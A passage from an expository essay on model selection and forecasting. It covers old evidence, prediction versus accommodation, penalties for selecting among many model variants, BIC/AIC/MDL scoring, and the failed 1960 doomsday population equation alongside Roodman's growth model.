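Colin Howson replied that we should use the probabilities we would have had if we hadn't known $E$. *The problem of old evidence*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, puts the reply in terms of likelihoods, saying that scientists had wrongly assumed the fact was equally probable whether or not the theory was true, and corrected that mistake when they thought it through. Daniel Garber proposed instead that the theory gains probability from the discovery that it implies the known fact. In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson rejects this approach and maintains that ordinary Bayesian theory already has a solution.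 The astronomer William Jefferys says in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* that Glymour's argument contains an elementary error.

Howson's reply works well for the likelihood of an explicit forecasting model. The 90% rule gives nine yeses and a no the same probability whether or not the person doing the calculation has seen the answers. The prior is more difficult because it should be the probability we would have given the model if we hadn't known the data, which is hard to work out once we do. Description length avoids this problem only if people chose the language before they saw the data, as Grünwald requires.

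### Prediction and accommodation

A related dispute is whether it matters that an author designed a model to fit the data. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén 2025) gives the usual definitions. A hypothesis *accommodates* data if its author designed it to fit them, and *predicts* data if it fits them without having been designed to. By the usual account, Einstein's theory predicted the shift in Mercury's orbit in this sense, even though the shift was already known, because he didn't use it to build the theory. *Predictivism* is the view that successful predictions are better evidence than successful accommodations.

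Suppose twenty yes/no questions resolved between 2015 and 2025. One forecaster fixed a prediction rule in 2015, and another designed one in 2025 to fit the known answers. Both rules give the actual answers a probability of 1 in 1,024, so both score 10 bits better than a fair coin. Is the 2015 rule more credible?

The philosopher Ronald Giere would have given the 2025 rule no credit. He argued that facts an author used to build a hypothesis had no chance of refuting it, so they can't support it. Howson's counterexample is an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. After many draws, we estimate the proportion from the results, and those same results strongly support the estimate. Mayo (2014) calls such hypotheses "use-constructed" and thinks some of them are well tested. In one of her examples, a teacher works out a class's average test score from the list of scores. The teacher built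 the claim from the data, but it could hardly fit the data if it were false. Dellsén adds that on Giere's view, a successful theory would lose all its support if somebody modified it to cover one more fact.

John Maynard Keynes took the opposite view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason makes the hypothesis stronger. For Keynes, the two rules can differ only in their priors. If the 2025 rule takes 6 more bits to describe, the 2015 rule leads by 6 bits, and if their descriptions are equally long, they tie.

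In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall argues that how far data support a theory depends on what its author used them for, not on whether the data or the theory came first. Data needed to set a theory's adjustable parameters support that version of the theory over other versions, but not the underlying theory. Other data are "use-novel" and support both. For example, ancient astronomers had to add extra circles to Ptolemy's system to match the occasional backward motion of the planets, while in Copernicus's system that motion follows from the earth's own movement. On this view, the 2025 rule gets full credit if its author could have derived it without the answers. If its author needed them to choose the parameters, the 10 bits show only that the rule is a good version of some more general model.

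Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, show that Bayesians can accept Worrall's rule only in special cases. In their example, two formulas each have three adjustable numbers and no allowance for error. Three data points fix all the numbers in both formulas and favour neither. The fourth point has a value of 10, which one formula predicts exactly, while the other predicts about 11.1 and is refuted. Here the data that set the numbers are separate from the data that test the formulas. But most forecasting models allow for error, and then the same data can do both. The four answers in our first example determine which values of $\theta$ are plausible, and they also count slightly against the adjustable model as a whole. Steele and Werndl discuss a climate study that used the same humidity records, from 1973 to 2003, both to estimate how strongly humidity had responded to human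 and natural influences and to conclude that natural influences alone couldn't explain the trend.

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober think the real danger is overfitting, which means matching the random errors in the data as well as the pattern. They suggest that accommodation is flawed only when it doesn't guard against this. If we can inspect both rules and penalise each for its adjustable parameters, the dates add no further evidence. If we can't see the rules or don't know how the forecasters built them, we should prefer the 2015 rule, because it can't have overfitted answers that didn't exist yet.

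Roger White argues that the date matters even when everything can be inspected. He compares a theorist to an archer whose aim may be good or bad. Suppose 1% of forecasters have a good method and the rest have a bad one. A good method beats the coin by 10 bits half the time, and a bad one does so one time in 1,000. The 2015 forecaster's success raises the probability that her method is good from 1% to about 83%. The 2025 forecaster would have matched the answers with either kind of method, so the probability that his is good stays at 1%.

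A Keynesian could reply that this information belongs in the prior, and in principle it does. But the score takes its prior from description length, which depends on a choice of language that nobody has been able to settle. White's argument is therefore strong in practice, because the date gives us information about a model's credibility that its length may not reflect. If both forecasters arrived at exactly the same rule, however, the successful 2015 prediction supports both copies equally.

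Accommodation has one advantage over prediction. Dellsén points out that someone who has already committed to a hypothesis may be tempted to manipulate the data to fit it, while someone who designs a hypothesis around existing data has no need to. The 2015 forecaster, for example, would have a motive to resolve ambiguous questions in her own favour.

### Selection among many models

Hindsight is easiest to correct for when it enters through fitted parameters, because the marginal likelihood averages over them. An author's knowledge of the outcomes can also influence decisions that never appear as parameters. Someone modelling AI progress has to choose a dataset, a start date, a quantity to predict, a type of curve and which systems to leave out. Each choice may be reasonable, but the author can see which ones make the model look good.

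The sequential calculation doesn't detect hindsight in the choice of model. If an author chooses a type of curve in 2025 and fits it only to data up to 2015, the later data can still influence the choice of curve, even though it doesn't affect the fitted parameters. If the author backtests ten curves and reports the best, the test data has become part of the training data. Views stated only in words leave even more room for choices made in hindsight.

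The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an old study of child-rearing that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. The study found several high correlations, but with so many pairs, some were likely to appear by chance. Mayo defends the teacher's calculation of the class average but rejects this kind of search.

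We can calculate how much selection could contribute. Five choices with four options each produce $4^5 = 1{,}024$ variants of a model. Suppose all of them were equally plausible beforehand, and the author reports the one with the highest likelihood, $L_{\max}$. The marginal likelihood of the whole set is the average of the 1,024 likelihoods $L_i$. None of them can be negative, so

$$\frac{1}{1024}\sum_{i=1}^{1024} L_i \;\ge\; \frac{L_{\max}}{1024}$$

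Since 1,024 is $2^{10}$, the set as a whole can score at most 10 bits worse than its best variant. The gap is 10 bits if every other variant gives the data almost no probability, 4 bits if 64 variants tie for the best fit and the rest fail completely, and zero if all the variants fit equally well. An apparent lead of 12 bits, or about 4,000 to 1, could therefore shrink to 2 bits, or 4 to 1, and a lead of 8 bits could become a deficit of 2 bits.

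Selection can account for a model's entire lead, as it does when the model just lists ten known answers. If each of the 1,024 variants predicts a different set of ten answers with certainty, one must get all ten right, but averaging over all of them does no better than a fair coin.

The 10 bits are also the length of a label that picks one variant out of 1,024, so they belong in the model's description length. A scorer who has already counted them there shouldn't subtract them again.

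The penalty for choosing a variant depends on how plausible it was beforehand, and the number of variants the author tried is only a rough guide to this. If there were good independent reasons to give one variant half of the prior probability, the penalty for choosing it is 1 bit, even if the author tested a thousand others out of curiosity. The penalty may be much larger for an author who tested only one variant but got the idea for it from glancing at the chart. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* similarly argues that formulas that balance simplicity against fit are reliable only if we have a reason to consider each candidate model that is independent of the data we are about to use.

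### Safeguards

Testing a model on a held-out period protects against parameters that fit the noise in earlier data. It protects against a convenient choice of curve or dataset only if the author didn't know what happened in that period and hasn't used it for testing before.

If the code and data are published, other people can change the start date or the type of curve and check whether the model keeps its lead. They could also run all 1,024 variants and average the likelihoods, which would replace the maximum penalty of 10 bits with the actual penalty. But they can't tell from the code which variants the author discarded, and the list of variants may itself reflect hindsight.

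Freezing a model is the most complete safeguard. If the author publishes the exact rule, the data source and the scoring method, later outcomes can't have influenced them. But freezing doesn't prevent selection among authors. If 1,024 people each freeze a different model and we hear only about the most successful one, we are again picking the best of 1,024, so we also need a record of the failures.

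Freezing a model also takes time to produce useful evidence. If the 90% rule had been chosen from 1,024 variants and given the full 10-bit penalty for that choice, it would need about 19 new questions to offset the penalty, at its average gain of 0.53 bits per question over a fair coin. With one question a year, that would take until the 2040s.

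## Scores that can be computed

Nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior, and even the marginal likelihood of a fairly ordinary model can require averaging over more combinations of parameter values than a computer can try. People who compare models therefore use scores that are easier to compute. Each combines a measure of fit with a penalty for complexity, but the penalties differ because the scores have different aims.

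### Bayes factors and the Occam factor

The *Bayes factor* between two models is the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. The prior odds between the models, multiplied by this ratio, give the posterior odds. For the four answers yes, yes, no, yes, the Bayes factor was 1/16 divided by 1/20, or 1.25 to 1 in favour of the fair coin.

The coin scored better even though the adjustable model includes it as the case $\theta = 1/2$. The physicist David MacKay explained such results by noting that every model has a total probability of 1 to divide among the datasets it could produce. A flexible model spreads its probability over many datasets, so each one gets less. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, repeat his example of what looks like one block behind a tree but could be two blocks of the same height side by side. If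 blocks came in 16 equally common heights, two blocks would match only one time in 16. The matching heights would then favour a single block by 16 to 1, or 4 bits, even if we found both explanations equally plausible beforehand.

They apply the same reasoning to Mercury's orbit. General relativity could explain only a narrow range of orbits, and the real one fell within it. Its rivals, such as an undiscovered planet or a modified law of gravity, could have explained many other orbits, so their marginal likelihoods were much lower.

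For a model with one adjustable parameter, a rough formula separates fit from flexibility:

$$P(D \mid M) \approx P(D \mid \hat\theta, M) \times \frac{\text{plausible range of } \theta \text{ after the data}}{\text{plausible range of } \theta \text{ before the data}}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the best-fitting value, and the fraction is the *Occam factor*. Suppose a trend model has a parameter for a change in the annual growth rate. Its author considers every change from −50 to +50 percentage points equally likely, and the data narrow this 100-point range to about 25 points. The Occam factor is 1/4, so the penalty for the parameter's flexibility is 2 bits. If the author had allowed changes from −100 to +100, the factor would be 1/8 and the penalty 3 bits, although the best-fitting curve and its forecasts would hardly change.

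Doubling the prior range of a parameter that the data pin down therefore lowers the model's score by 1 bit. Doubling the ranges of five such parameters lowers it by 5 bits, or odds of 32 to 1. Infinite ranges don't avoid the need to choose a range, because they make the marginal likelihood zero. Doubling doesn't change the score if the data carry no information about the parameter, since the posterior range doubles too, and it can raise the score if the old range left out the best value. A critic could make almost any model lose the comparison by giving its parameters absurdly wide ranges, so a Bayes factor means little unless its author also publishes the priors.

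### BIC and AIC

The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which the statistician Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978, leaves the priors out:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat L$$

Here $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters, $n$ is the number of data points and $\hat L$ is the best-fit likelihood. A lower BIC is better, and half the difference between two models' BICs is roughly the natural logarithm of their Bayes factor. The $\ln n$ comes from the Occam factor. The plausible range of a parameter usually shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves the range and adds 1 bit to the penalty for that parameter. BIC includes this effect but drops every term that doesn't grow with $n$, such as the one that depends on the width of the prior. Lotfi and colleagues call BIC a crude approximation and say that in practice it tends to favour models with too few constraints.

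Hirotugu Akaike had already published a different criterion, now called the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC), in 1974:

$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2 \ln \hat L$$

A model usually fits the data used to fit it better than it will fit new data from the same source. Akaike showed that, with plenty of data and a model close to the truth, $\ln \hat L$ overstates the model's performance on new data by about 1 per parameter. AIC subtracts this excess and, like BIC, multiplies the result by −2.

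BIC is designed to identify the true model, and AIC to choose the model that will predict best. If the true model is on the list, the chance that it has the best BIC approaches 100% as data accumulate. This isn't so for AIC. If the true trend is straight and we add one unnecessary parameter, the larger model has the better AIC about 16% of the time, even with a lot of data. It has the better BIC less than 1% of the time with 1,000 data points, and the rate keeps falling as more are added. But with that much data, an unnecessary parameter does little harm to predictions, and leaving out a small real effect can do more. AIC is therefore usually the better choice for prediction when every model is only an approximation, as in most forecasting.

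Akaike's "new data" are fresh measurements over the same range as the old ones, like a second survey of the same years. So AIC doesn't estimate how well a model will predict ten years past the end of its data, which is what a long-range forecaster needs to know.

### A trend through twelve points

Suppose we have one measurement a year for twelve years. A straight trend has three parameters: its level, its slope and the typical size of the errors. A second model adds a bend, which is a change of slope at a date fixed in advance. The bend cuts the residual sum of squares (the total of the squared gaps between the model and the data) by 17%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, $-2 \ln \hat L$ equals $n$ times the logarithm of that sum, plus a constant, so the bend improves the fit by

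$$12 \ln \frac{1}{0.83} = 2.24$$

The trend with a bend scores better under AIC, which adds a penalty of 2 for the extra parameter, but the straight trend scores better under BIC, which adds $\ln 12 = 2.48$.

AIC's penalty is too small for such short records. A standard correction, which Clifford Hurvich and Chih-Ling Tsai recommended in 1989, adds $2k(k+1)/(n-k-1)$ to each model's AIC. The correction adds 3 for the straight trend and 5.71 for the bend, which raises the total penalty for bending from 2 to 4.71.

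| Score | Penalty for the bend | Gain in fit | Winner | Cut in residuals needed for the bend to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2.00 | 2.24 | Bend | 15% |
| BIC | 2.48 | 2.24 | Straight | 19% |
| Corrected AIC | 4.71 | 2.24 | Straight | 32% |

The straight trend's BIC is only 0.25 lower than the bend's, a difference of 0.18 bits, or odds of about 1.1 to 1. If the two models were equally plausible beforehand, the straight trend now has a probability of 53% and the bend 47%. Someone who reports only that they rejected the bend based on BIC is hiding a near tie. A forecaster could reasonably keep both models and average their predictions.

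A 17% cut is also weak evidence of a bend. If the trend were straight, random errors alone would produce a cut at least that large about one time in five. If the author chose the date of the bend by looking at the chart, the date is another fitted parameter and all the penalties in the table are too small.

Whether the bend improves the score depends on the prior, which the Occam factor includes and BIC leaves out. The bend improves the fit by 1.61 bits. BIC's penalty is 1.79 bits, equal to the Occam penalty for a prior about 3.5 times as wide as the range left by the data. The author in the earlier example used a prior four times as wide as that range, so the penalty would be 2 bits and the bend would worsen the score by 0.39 bits. If that author had considered only changes between −25 and +25 points, the penalty would be 1 bit and the bend would improve the score by 0.61 bits.

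### Minimum description length

Grünwald's sum of the bits for the hypothesis and the bits for the data is the *two-part* form of minimum description length. If a hypothesis has adjustable parameters, rounding them too coarsely adds bits to the data, while stating them too precisely adds unnecessary bits to the hypothesis. The best rounding step is usually proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ data points, which takes about $\tfrac12 \log_2 n$ bits per parameter, plus a constant. For twelve points, $\tfrac12 \log_2 n$ is 1.79 bits, the same as BIC's penalty per parameter. BIC drops the constant, which depends on the range of values the code allows.

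The second form needs no code for parameter values. *Normalized maximum likelihood* (NML) gives the data the probability

$$P_{\mathrm{NML}}(D) = \frac{P(D \mid \hat\theta(D))}{\sum_{D'} P(D' \mid \hat\theta(D'))}$$

The numerator is the best-fit likelihood, and the denominator is the sum of the best-fit likelihoods of every possible dataset $D'$ of the same size, so the denominator measures how much the model could have fitted. For four yes/no questions there are 16 possible sets of answers. The fair coin has nothing to adjust, so its total is 1. A model that can memorise any set of answers gives each one a probability of 1, so its total is 16 and it always scores 4 bits, the same as the coin. The model with an adjustable $\theta$ has a total of 3.22, which adds 1.69 bits to its score.

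| Four answers | Best fit (bits) | Marginal likelihood (bits) | NML (bits) | Fair coin (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four yes | 0 | 2.32 | 1.69 | 4 |
| Three yes, one no | 3.25 | 4.32 | 4.93 | 4 |
| Two yes, two no | 4 | 4.91 | 5.69 | 4 |

The marginal likelihoods in the table assume that every value of $\theta$ is equally likely at the start. They are between 0.91 and 2.32 bits worse than the best fit, depending on the answers. NML is always 1.69 bits worse, and no method can guarantee a smaller gap.

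NML doesn't use a prior, but it can still require an arbitrary choice. For a straight trend with normally distributed errors, the sum in the denominator becomes an integral, which is infinite unless we limit the values that the data or the parameters can take. The width of those limits affects the score, just as the width of a prior does.

Bickel (2016), in *Computable priors sharpened into Occam's razors*, defines simplicity differently. The method starts with an ordinary prior and multiplies the weight of each rule by $2^{-H}$, where $H$ is the average number of bits of surprise per outcome if the rule is true. This is easy to compute for many models. A fair coin has an $H$ of 1 bit and a rule that gives yes a 90% probability has an $H$ of 0.47 bits, so the 90% rule gains 0.53 bits on the coin before any data arrive. In the language used earlier, the coin was ahead by 4 bits because it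 takes no extra digits to describe. Bickel's method favors predictability, so a forecaster would get credit just for having a very confident model. For yes/no outcomes this credit is at most 1 bit, so even a short record can outweigh it.

### A single parameter that fits any data

AIC and BIC measure complexity by counting parameters. In 2018 Steven Piantadosi of the University of Rochester showed how badly this can fail by constructing an equation with one parameter that can fit any scatter plot. His examples included one in the shape of an elephant, as Mother Jones' *how to draw an elephant using trigonometry* (2018) reported. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, builds a similar function:

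$$f_\alpha(x) = \sin^2\!\left(2^{x\tau} \arcsin \sqrt{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the position of a data point (0, 1, 2 and so on), $\tau$ sets the accuracy in binary digits, and $\alpha$ is the only number to fit.

The trick is easier to see without the sine. If the data are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5, which are 0.01, 0.11 and 0.10 in binary, joining the digits after the point gives the parameter 0.011110, or 0.46875 in decimal. The parameter's first two binary digits after the point give the first data point. Multiplying it by 4 and dropping the whole-number part moves the digits two places left, so the first two now give the second data point. Repeating this step gives the third. The sine version does the same with a smooth curve.

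Encoding fifty points at eight bits each requires a parameter of 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits. Boué stresses that the parameter stores the data without compressing them, so the function cannot predict what comes next.

We can compare the function with a straight line on twelve points that range from 0 to 1. If the line's typical error is 0.1 and the function's is 1/256, the function's closer fit saves about 56 bits. BIC would also favor the function for having one parameter fewer. But a two-part message needs 96 bits to state that function's parameter, so the function loses to the line by more than 30 bits. Extra digits don't help, because each one halves the errors, which saves 1 bit per data point, but also lengthens the parameter by 1 bit per data point.

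Counting parameters can also overstate a model's complexity. If the priors keep most of the parameters close to zero, the model may behave like one with far fewer parameters.

### Marginal likelihood as a guide to prediction

A forecaster wants the model that will predict best once it has been fitted. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the marginal likelihood instead measures how probable the data were under the model's prior. A model with vague priors makes poor early predictions, which lower its marginal likelihood even if it predicts very well later, as in Fong and Holmes's straight-line example.

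The test used 100 noisy data points from wavy curves made by adding sines and cosines of nine frequencies. One model used all nine frequencies, so it included the true curve. The other used only three and couldn't match it. The nine-frequency model predicted better once it had more than about 50 points, but the three-frequency model had the higher log marginal likelihood, 53.8 to 28.9 in natural logarithms, a lead of about 36 bits. The three-frequency model continued to score higher until there were 297 points.

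The nine-frequency model lost because its priors allowed the coefficients of the highest frequency to vary 81 times as widely as they did in the process that generated the true curve. When the researchers gave the model priors that matched this process, it did well with both small and large datasets, with the same number of parameters.

A second experiment compared 25 neural networks for classifying images. The researchers varied how tightly the priors held the networks' parameters near zero. This hardly affected accuracy on new images, but it greatly changed the networks' ranking by estimated marginal likelihood. The estimates correlated positively with accuracy when the priors were tight and negatively when they were loose. The experiment used an approximation known to penalise large networks heavily, so it is weaker evidence against the marginal likelihood itself than the experiment with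 curves, which used an exact calculation.

Their remedy, the *conditional marginal likelihood*, leaves out the early predictions, much as Fong and Holmes had recommended. With 85 of the 100 points used for learning, the nine-frequency model scored much better.

In *On Bayesian Model Selection* (ICLR Blogposts), Andreas Kirsch replied that the conditional version is so close to cross-validation that its advantage is unclear. He also found that the code for one of the neural-network charts calculated an ordinary validation score instead of the new measure. The researchers corrected the chart and answered that the error affected a single panel, that most of their experiments were exact, and that they had never meant to replace cross-validation. In Kirsch's own test, with three linear models and up to 500 data points, the full marginal likelihood failed to identify the best predictor. The conditional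 version, with half the data used for learning, identified it only once it had about four-fifths of the points. Kirsch concluded that no single criterion suits every purpose.

I think the objection holds for the vague priors that people often use by default, but it matters less for short records. With fewer than 50 points, the three-frequency model did predict better, although it was false, and the marginal likelihood ranked it first. A forecaster with twelve data points is probably in that position. The test points also came from the same range as the training points, so the experiment, like AIC, gives little information about predictions far outside that range.

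### Algorithmic probability in real time series

Some researchers have adapted Solomonoff's idea by replacing the shortest program with the output of an ordinary compression method. In *A Note on A Priori Forecasting and Simplicity Bias in Time Series*, Dingle, Kamal and Hamzi (2022) asked whether simple patterns are more common than complex ones in real statistics. They took about 36,000 World Bank series, on subjects such as health, education and energy, and cut each to 15 consecutive years. They turned each series into a string of 0s and 1s in three ways. The first marked whether each value was above the series' average, so 23.5, 28.1, 19.5, 18.3 became 1100. The second marked whether the series rose from year to year. The third did the same after removing any straight-line trend.

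To estimate a string's complexity $\tilde K(x)$, they used a method that counts how many new fragments appear as one reads through the string, and rescaled the result to run from about 0 to 15 bits. The theory then suggests a ceiling on how common each pattern can be:

$$P(x) \le 2^{-\tilde K(x)}$$

The ceiling roughly matched the data, although many patterns were far rarer than it allowed. The researchers also drew 10,000 pairs of series and guessed that the simpler pattern in each pair was the more common one, where random guessing would be right half the time.

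| How the series became 0s and 1s | All series | Health series only |
|---|---|---|
| Above or below average | 81% | 75% |
| Up or down | 84% | 88% |
| Up or down, trend removed | 59% | 55% |

These percentages make the method look better at forecasting than it is. A series that rises every year becomes a row of 1s, one of the simplest possible strings, and such series are common because many social and economic statistics grow steadily. When the researchers removed the trend, most of the accuracy disappeared. They say this is because most of the series then followed only two or three patterns. The method also predicts which shapes are common across a large collection, not what a particular series will do next. Earlier work by Boris Ryabko came closer to predicting a particular series by choosing the continuation that compressed best together with the series so far.

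The test shows that the bias toward simplicity isn't just a result of the method. In artificial random walks, where each step is independent of the last, the up-or-down strings showed no bias toward simple patterns. But the other two ways of making strings produced some simplicity bias even there, so part of the bias in the World Bank data may come from converting the data to strings.

*Retrodicting Chaotic Systems* (Dingle, Hamzi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to reconstructing the past. It considers formulas that turn one number into the next, where each result could have come from two different numbers. After $n$ steps there are usually $2^n$ possible starting values. In the paper's example, a starting value of 0.35 leads to 0.88111296 after three steps, as do seven other starting values. Six of the eight have long decimal expansions, such as 0.7312… and 0.0566…, and the other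 two are 0.35 and 0.65. Keeping only the two simplest reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 1. The method worked for some formulas and settings but not for others. It assumes that the true starting value is simple, so it would be useless if someone had picked that value at random from the eight candidates.

*Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) accepts that natural processes contain neither universal machines nor purely random programs, but argues that approximations to algorithmic probability are still useful.

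Large neural networks trained on many time series may also favor simplicity without being explicitly designed to. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a test in which such networks received the beginning of a series and two possible continuations, one simple and one complex. The larger network gave the simple continuation a higher probability more consistently than the smaller ones. This bias could help the networks avoid fitting noise, but it would also make them slow to predict a real change in a trend.

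## The forecasting record of simple models that fit the past

People score models by simplicity and fit because they expect high-scoring models to forecast well. The strongest counterexample is an equation for world population that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in *Science* in 1960. It had only three fitted constants and closely matched two thousand years of population estimates, but it predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. When that date came, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*.

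### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets more crowded, like fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and work together, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the dangers around it. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population $N$:

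$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1+1/k}$$

The solution is a hyperbola:

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}$$

Here $t_0$ is the date at which the population becomes infinite. They fitted the curve to 24 estimates from the time of Christ to the 1950s and got $t_0 = 2026.87$, $K = 1.79 \times 10^{11}$ and $k = 0.990$. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Because $k$ is so close to 1, later writers often omit it, leaving two constants. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* calls this version "astonishingly simple" and extremely accurate for the years 1 to 1958.

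The growth rate at any time $t$ is $k/(t_0 - t)$, so it doubles whenever the time left before $t_0$ halves. Each doubling of the population takes about half of the time left, so infinitely many doublings can happen before $t_0$. The table compares the equation with United Nations population estimates.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Annual growth in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
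| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1985 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.4% |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0% |
| 2005 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 4.6% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 | 42% |

For three decades the population was larger than the equation predicted. Umpleby's website lists follow-ups in *Science* with titles such as "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (UA.News, 2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who says that the equation did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994. The predicted and actual populations were so close in those years that small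 differences between population estimates could explain the disagreement.

The growth rate showed the problem much earlier. According to David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half. The equation required only 1.7% in 1968, but it also required the rate to keep rising. The rate stopped rising about 25 years before the total fell below the equation's prediction, so anyone who checked only the total would have thought the equation was doing well long after its main assumption had failed.

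The equation doesn't give probabilities, so we have to add an error term to score it. If its percentage errors follow a normal distribution with the 7% spread that its authors found, the penalty compared with a perfect prediction is 11 bits for the 2005 population, 33 bits for 2010 and more than 700 bits for 2024. The 2024 penalty is larger than any plausible advantage in simplicity.

### What could have warned a reader in 1960

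Neither the equation's description length nor its fit gave any reason to doubt its forecast, since it fitted two thousand years of data with only three constants. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also reported a kind of backtest, which found that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the backtest measured these errors against the paper's own estimate of 2026, so it showed only that earlier data would have led to a similar curve.

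"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also pointed out that it was extrapolating only 4% beyond its last observation. That is true in years, but misleading for a curve that speeds up. In the equation, population doubles almost five times between year 0 and 1958, then infinitely many times by 2026. The forecast held for about one of those further doublings, from 2.7 billion in 1958 to 5.6 billion in 1993.

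The score would have favoured the equation over a rival model in which the population follows the same curve until some year between 1960 and 2026 and then grows more slowly. Every version of this rival fits the data up to 1958 exactly as well as the equation does. If it takes 4 more bits to specify that a slowdown happens and another 6 to specify in which of the 67 years, each version is about 10 bits behind. All 67 together are only 4 bits behind, which puts the unbroken curve ahead by 16 to 1.

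Description length leaves out knowledge that should have warned a reader. Some of the highest national birth rates in 1960 were about 50 births a year per 1,000 people. If the whole world had reached that rate and nobody had died, the population would have grown by 5% a year. The equation's growth rate passes 5% in 2007, so a reader in 1960 could have worked out that actual growth had to fall below the equation's rate within 47 years. A prior that included this fact would have given almost no probability to the curve continuing past 2007 and divided the rest among the possible dates for a slowdown. A reader could not have determined from the data which date was right.

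A reader could also have doubted the precision of the fit. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) uses uncertainty ranges of ±75% for population estimates for the year 1, ±25% for 1700 and ±5% for 1900. Roodman also notes that historians have often copied or adjusted one another's figures. Von Foerster and his colleagues removed estimates that they suspected were copies, but their fit's typical error of 7% was still much smaller than the uncertainty in most of their data. If the real errors were 25% instead of 7%, a likelihood lead of 13 bits over another curve would shrink to 1 bit.

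The doomsday date was more uncertain than the reported ±5.5 years. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve with doomsday around 2100 and a $k$ of 1.17 also fits the old data reasonably well. When Roodman fitted a related model to population figures through 2019, the median date moved to 2175.

The paper's subtitle added the condition that the population "grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Roodman thinks the authors were partly joking. They wanted governments to control population growth and treated the trend as something people could change. The condition doesn't make the equation a better forecast, because every extrapolation assumes that the past pattern will continue.

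### Roodman's model of economic growth

Roodman was studying growth for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and he applied the same basic idea to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and reaches $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He added random shocks, so that the model gives a probability distribution for each future year. Roodman describes it informally as

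$$\text{growth rate of } Y = s\,Y^B + \delta + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is GWP, $\delta$ is a constant rate of gain or loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the random shock. The model has four parameters: $s$, $B$, $\delta$ and the size of the shocks. If $B$ is zero, growth is exponential on average. If $B$ is positive, a larger economy tends to grow faster. His preferred estimate of $B$ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of GWP raises the first term by about 46%.

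When Roodman fitted the model to the whole series and simulated 10,000 histories from 10,000 BCE, actual GWP stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. The close fit is less impressive because the model's parameters came from the same data. In a stricter test, he took each date from 1600 on, fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated what might come next and found the actual figure's percentile among the simulations. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, in no particular order.

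Gross world product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model expected from the data up to 1700, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. If the model were right, three results in a row above the 90th percentile would occur somewhere among 14 only about 1% of the time. The four results since 1990 were all low, because the economy had grown more slowly and steadily than the model predicted. The model therefore underestimated growth during the industrial revolution and overestimated it in recent decades, and the recent decades matter more for a forecast that starts today.

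Roodman's model implies that gross world product will become infinite, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way. It gives a probability of about $10^{-69}$ that this never happens. Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output, and he explains that his probabilities leave out uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure. That uncertainty can be very large. When he simulated a growth model with a natural resource that production uses up, output rose towards an explosion and then crashed to zero.

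Changing the data moved the date less than changing the structure did, but the direction of the changes is informative.

| Data | Median date of infinite GWP |
|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE to 2019 (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, with all figures lowered by their uncertainty | 2050 |
| The same, with all figures raised by their uncertainty | 2043 |
| From 1 million BCE to 2019 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
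| From 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 2031 |
| From 10,000 BCE to 2000, with another economist's GWP estimates | 2022 |

In 2000, this model would have predicted the explosion in 2031, or in 2022 with the other estimates. With nineteen more years of data, the main forecast was 16 years later, in 2047.

Roodman's statistical test overwhelmingly rejects steady exponential growth for the full 12,000-year series. Yet income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and economists who start from that record expect modest future growth. The forecast depends largely on whether one uses 12,000 years of data or 200, and we can't determine which period is more relevant from the number of parameters or the fit.

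### Simple and complex methods

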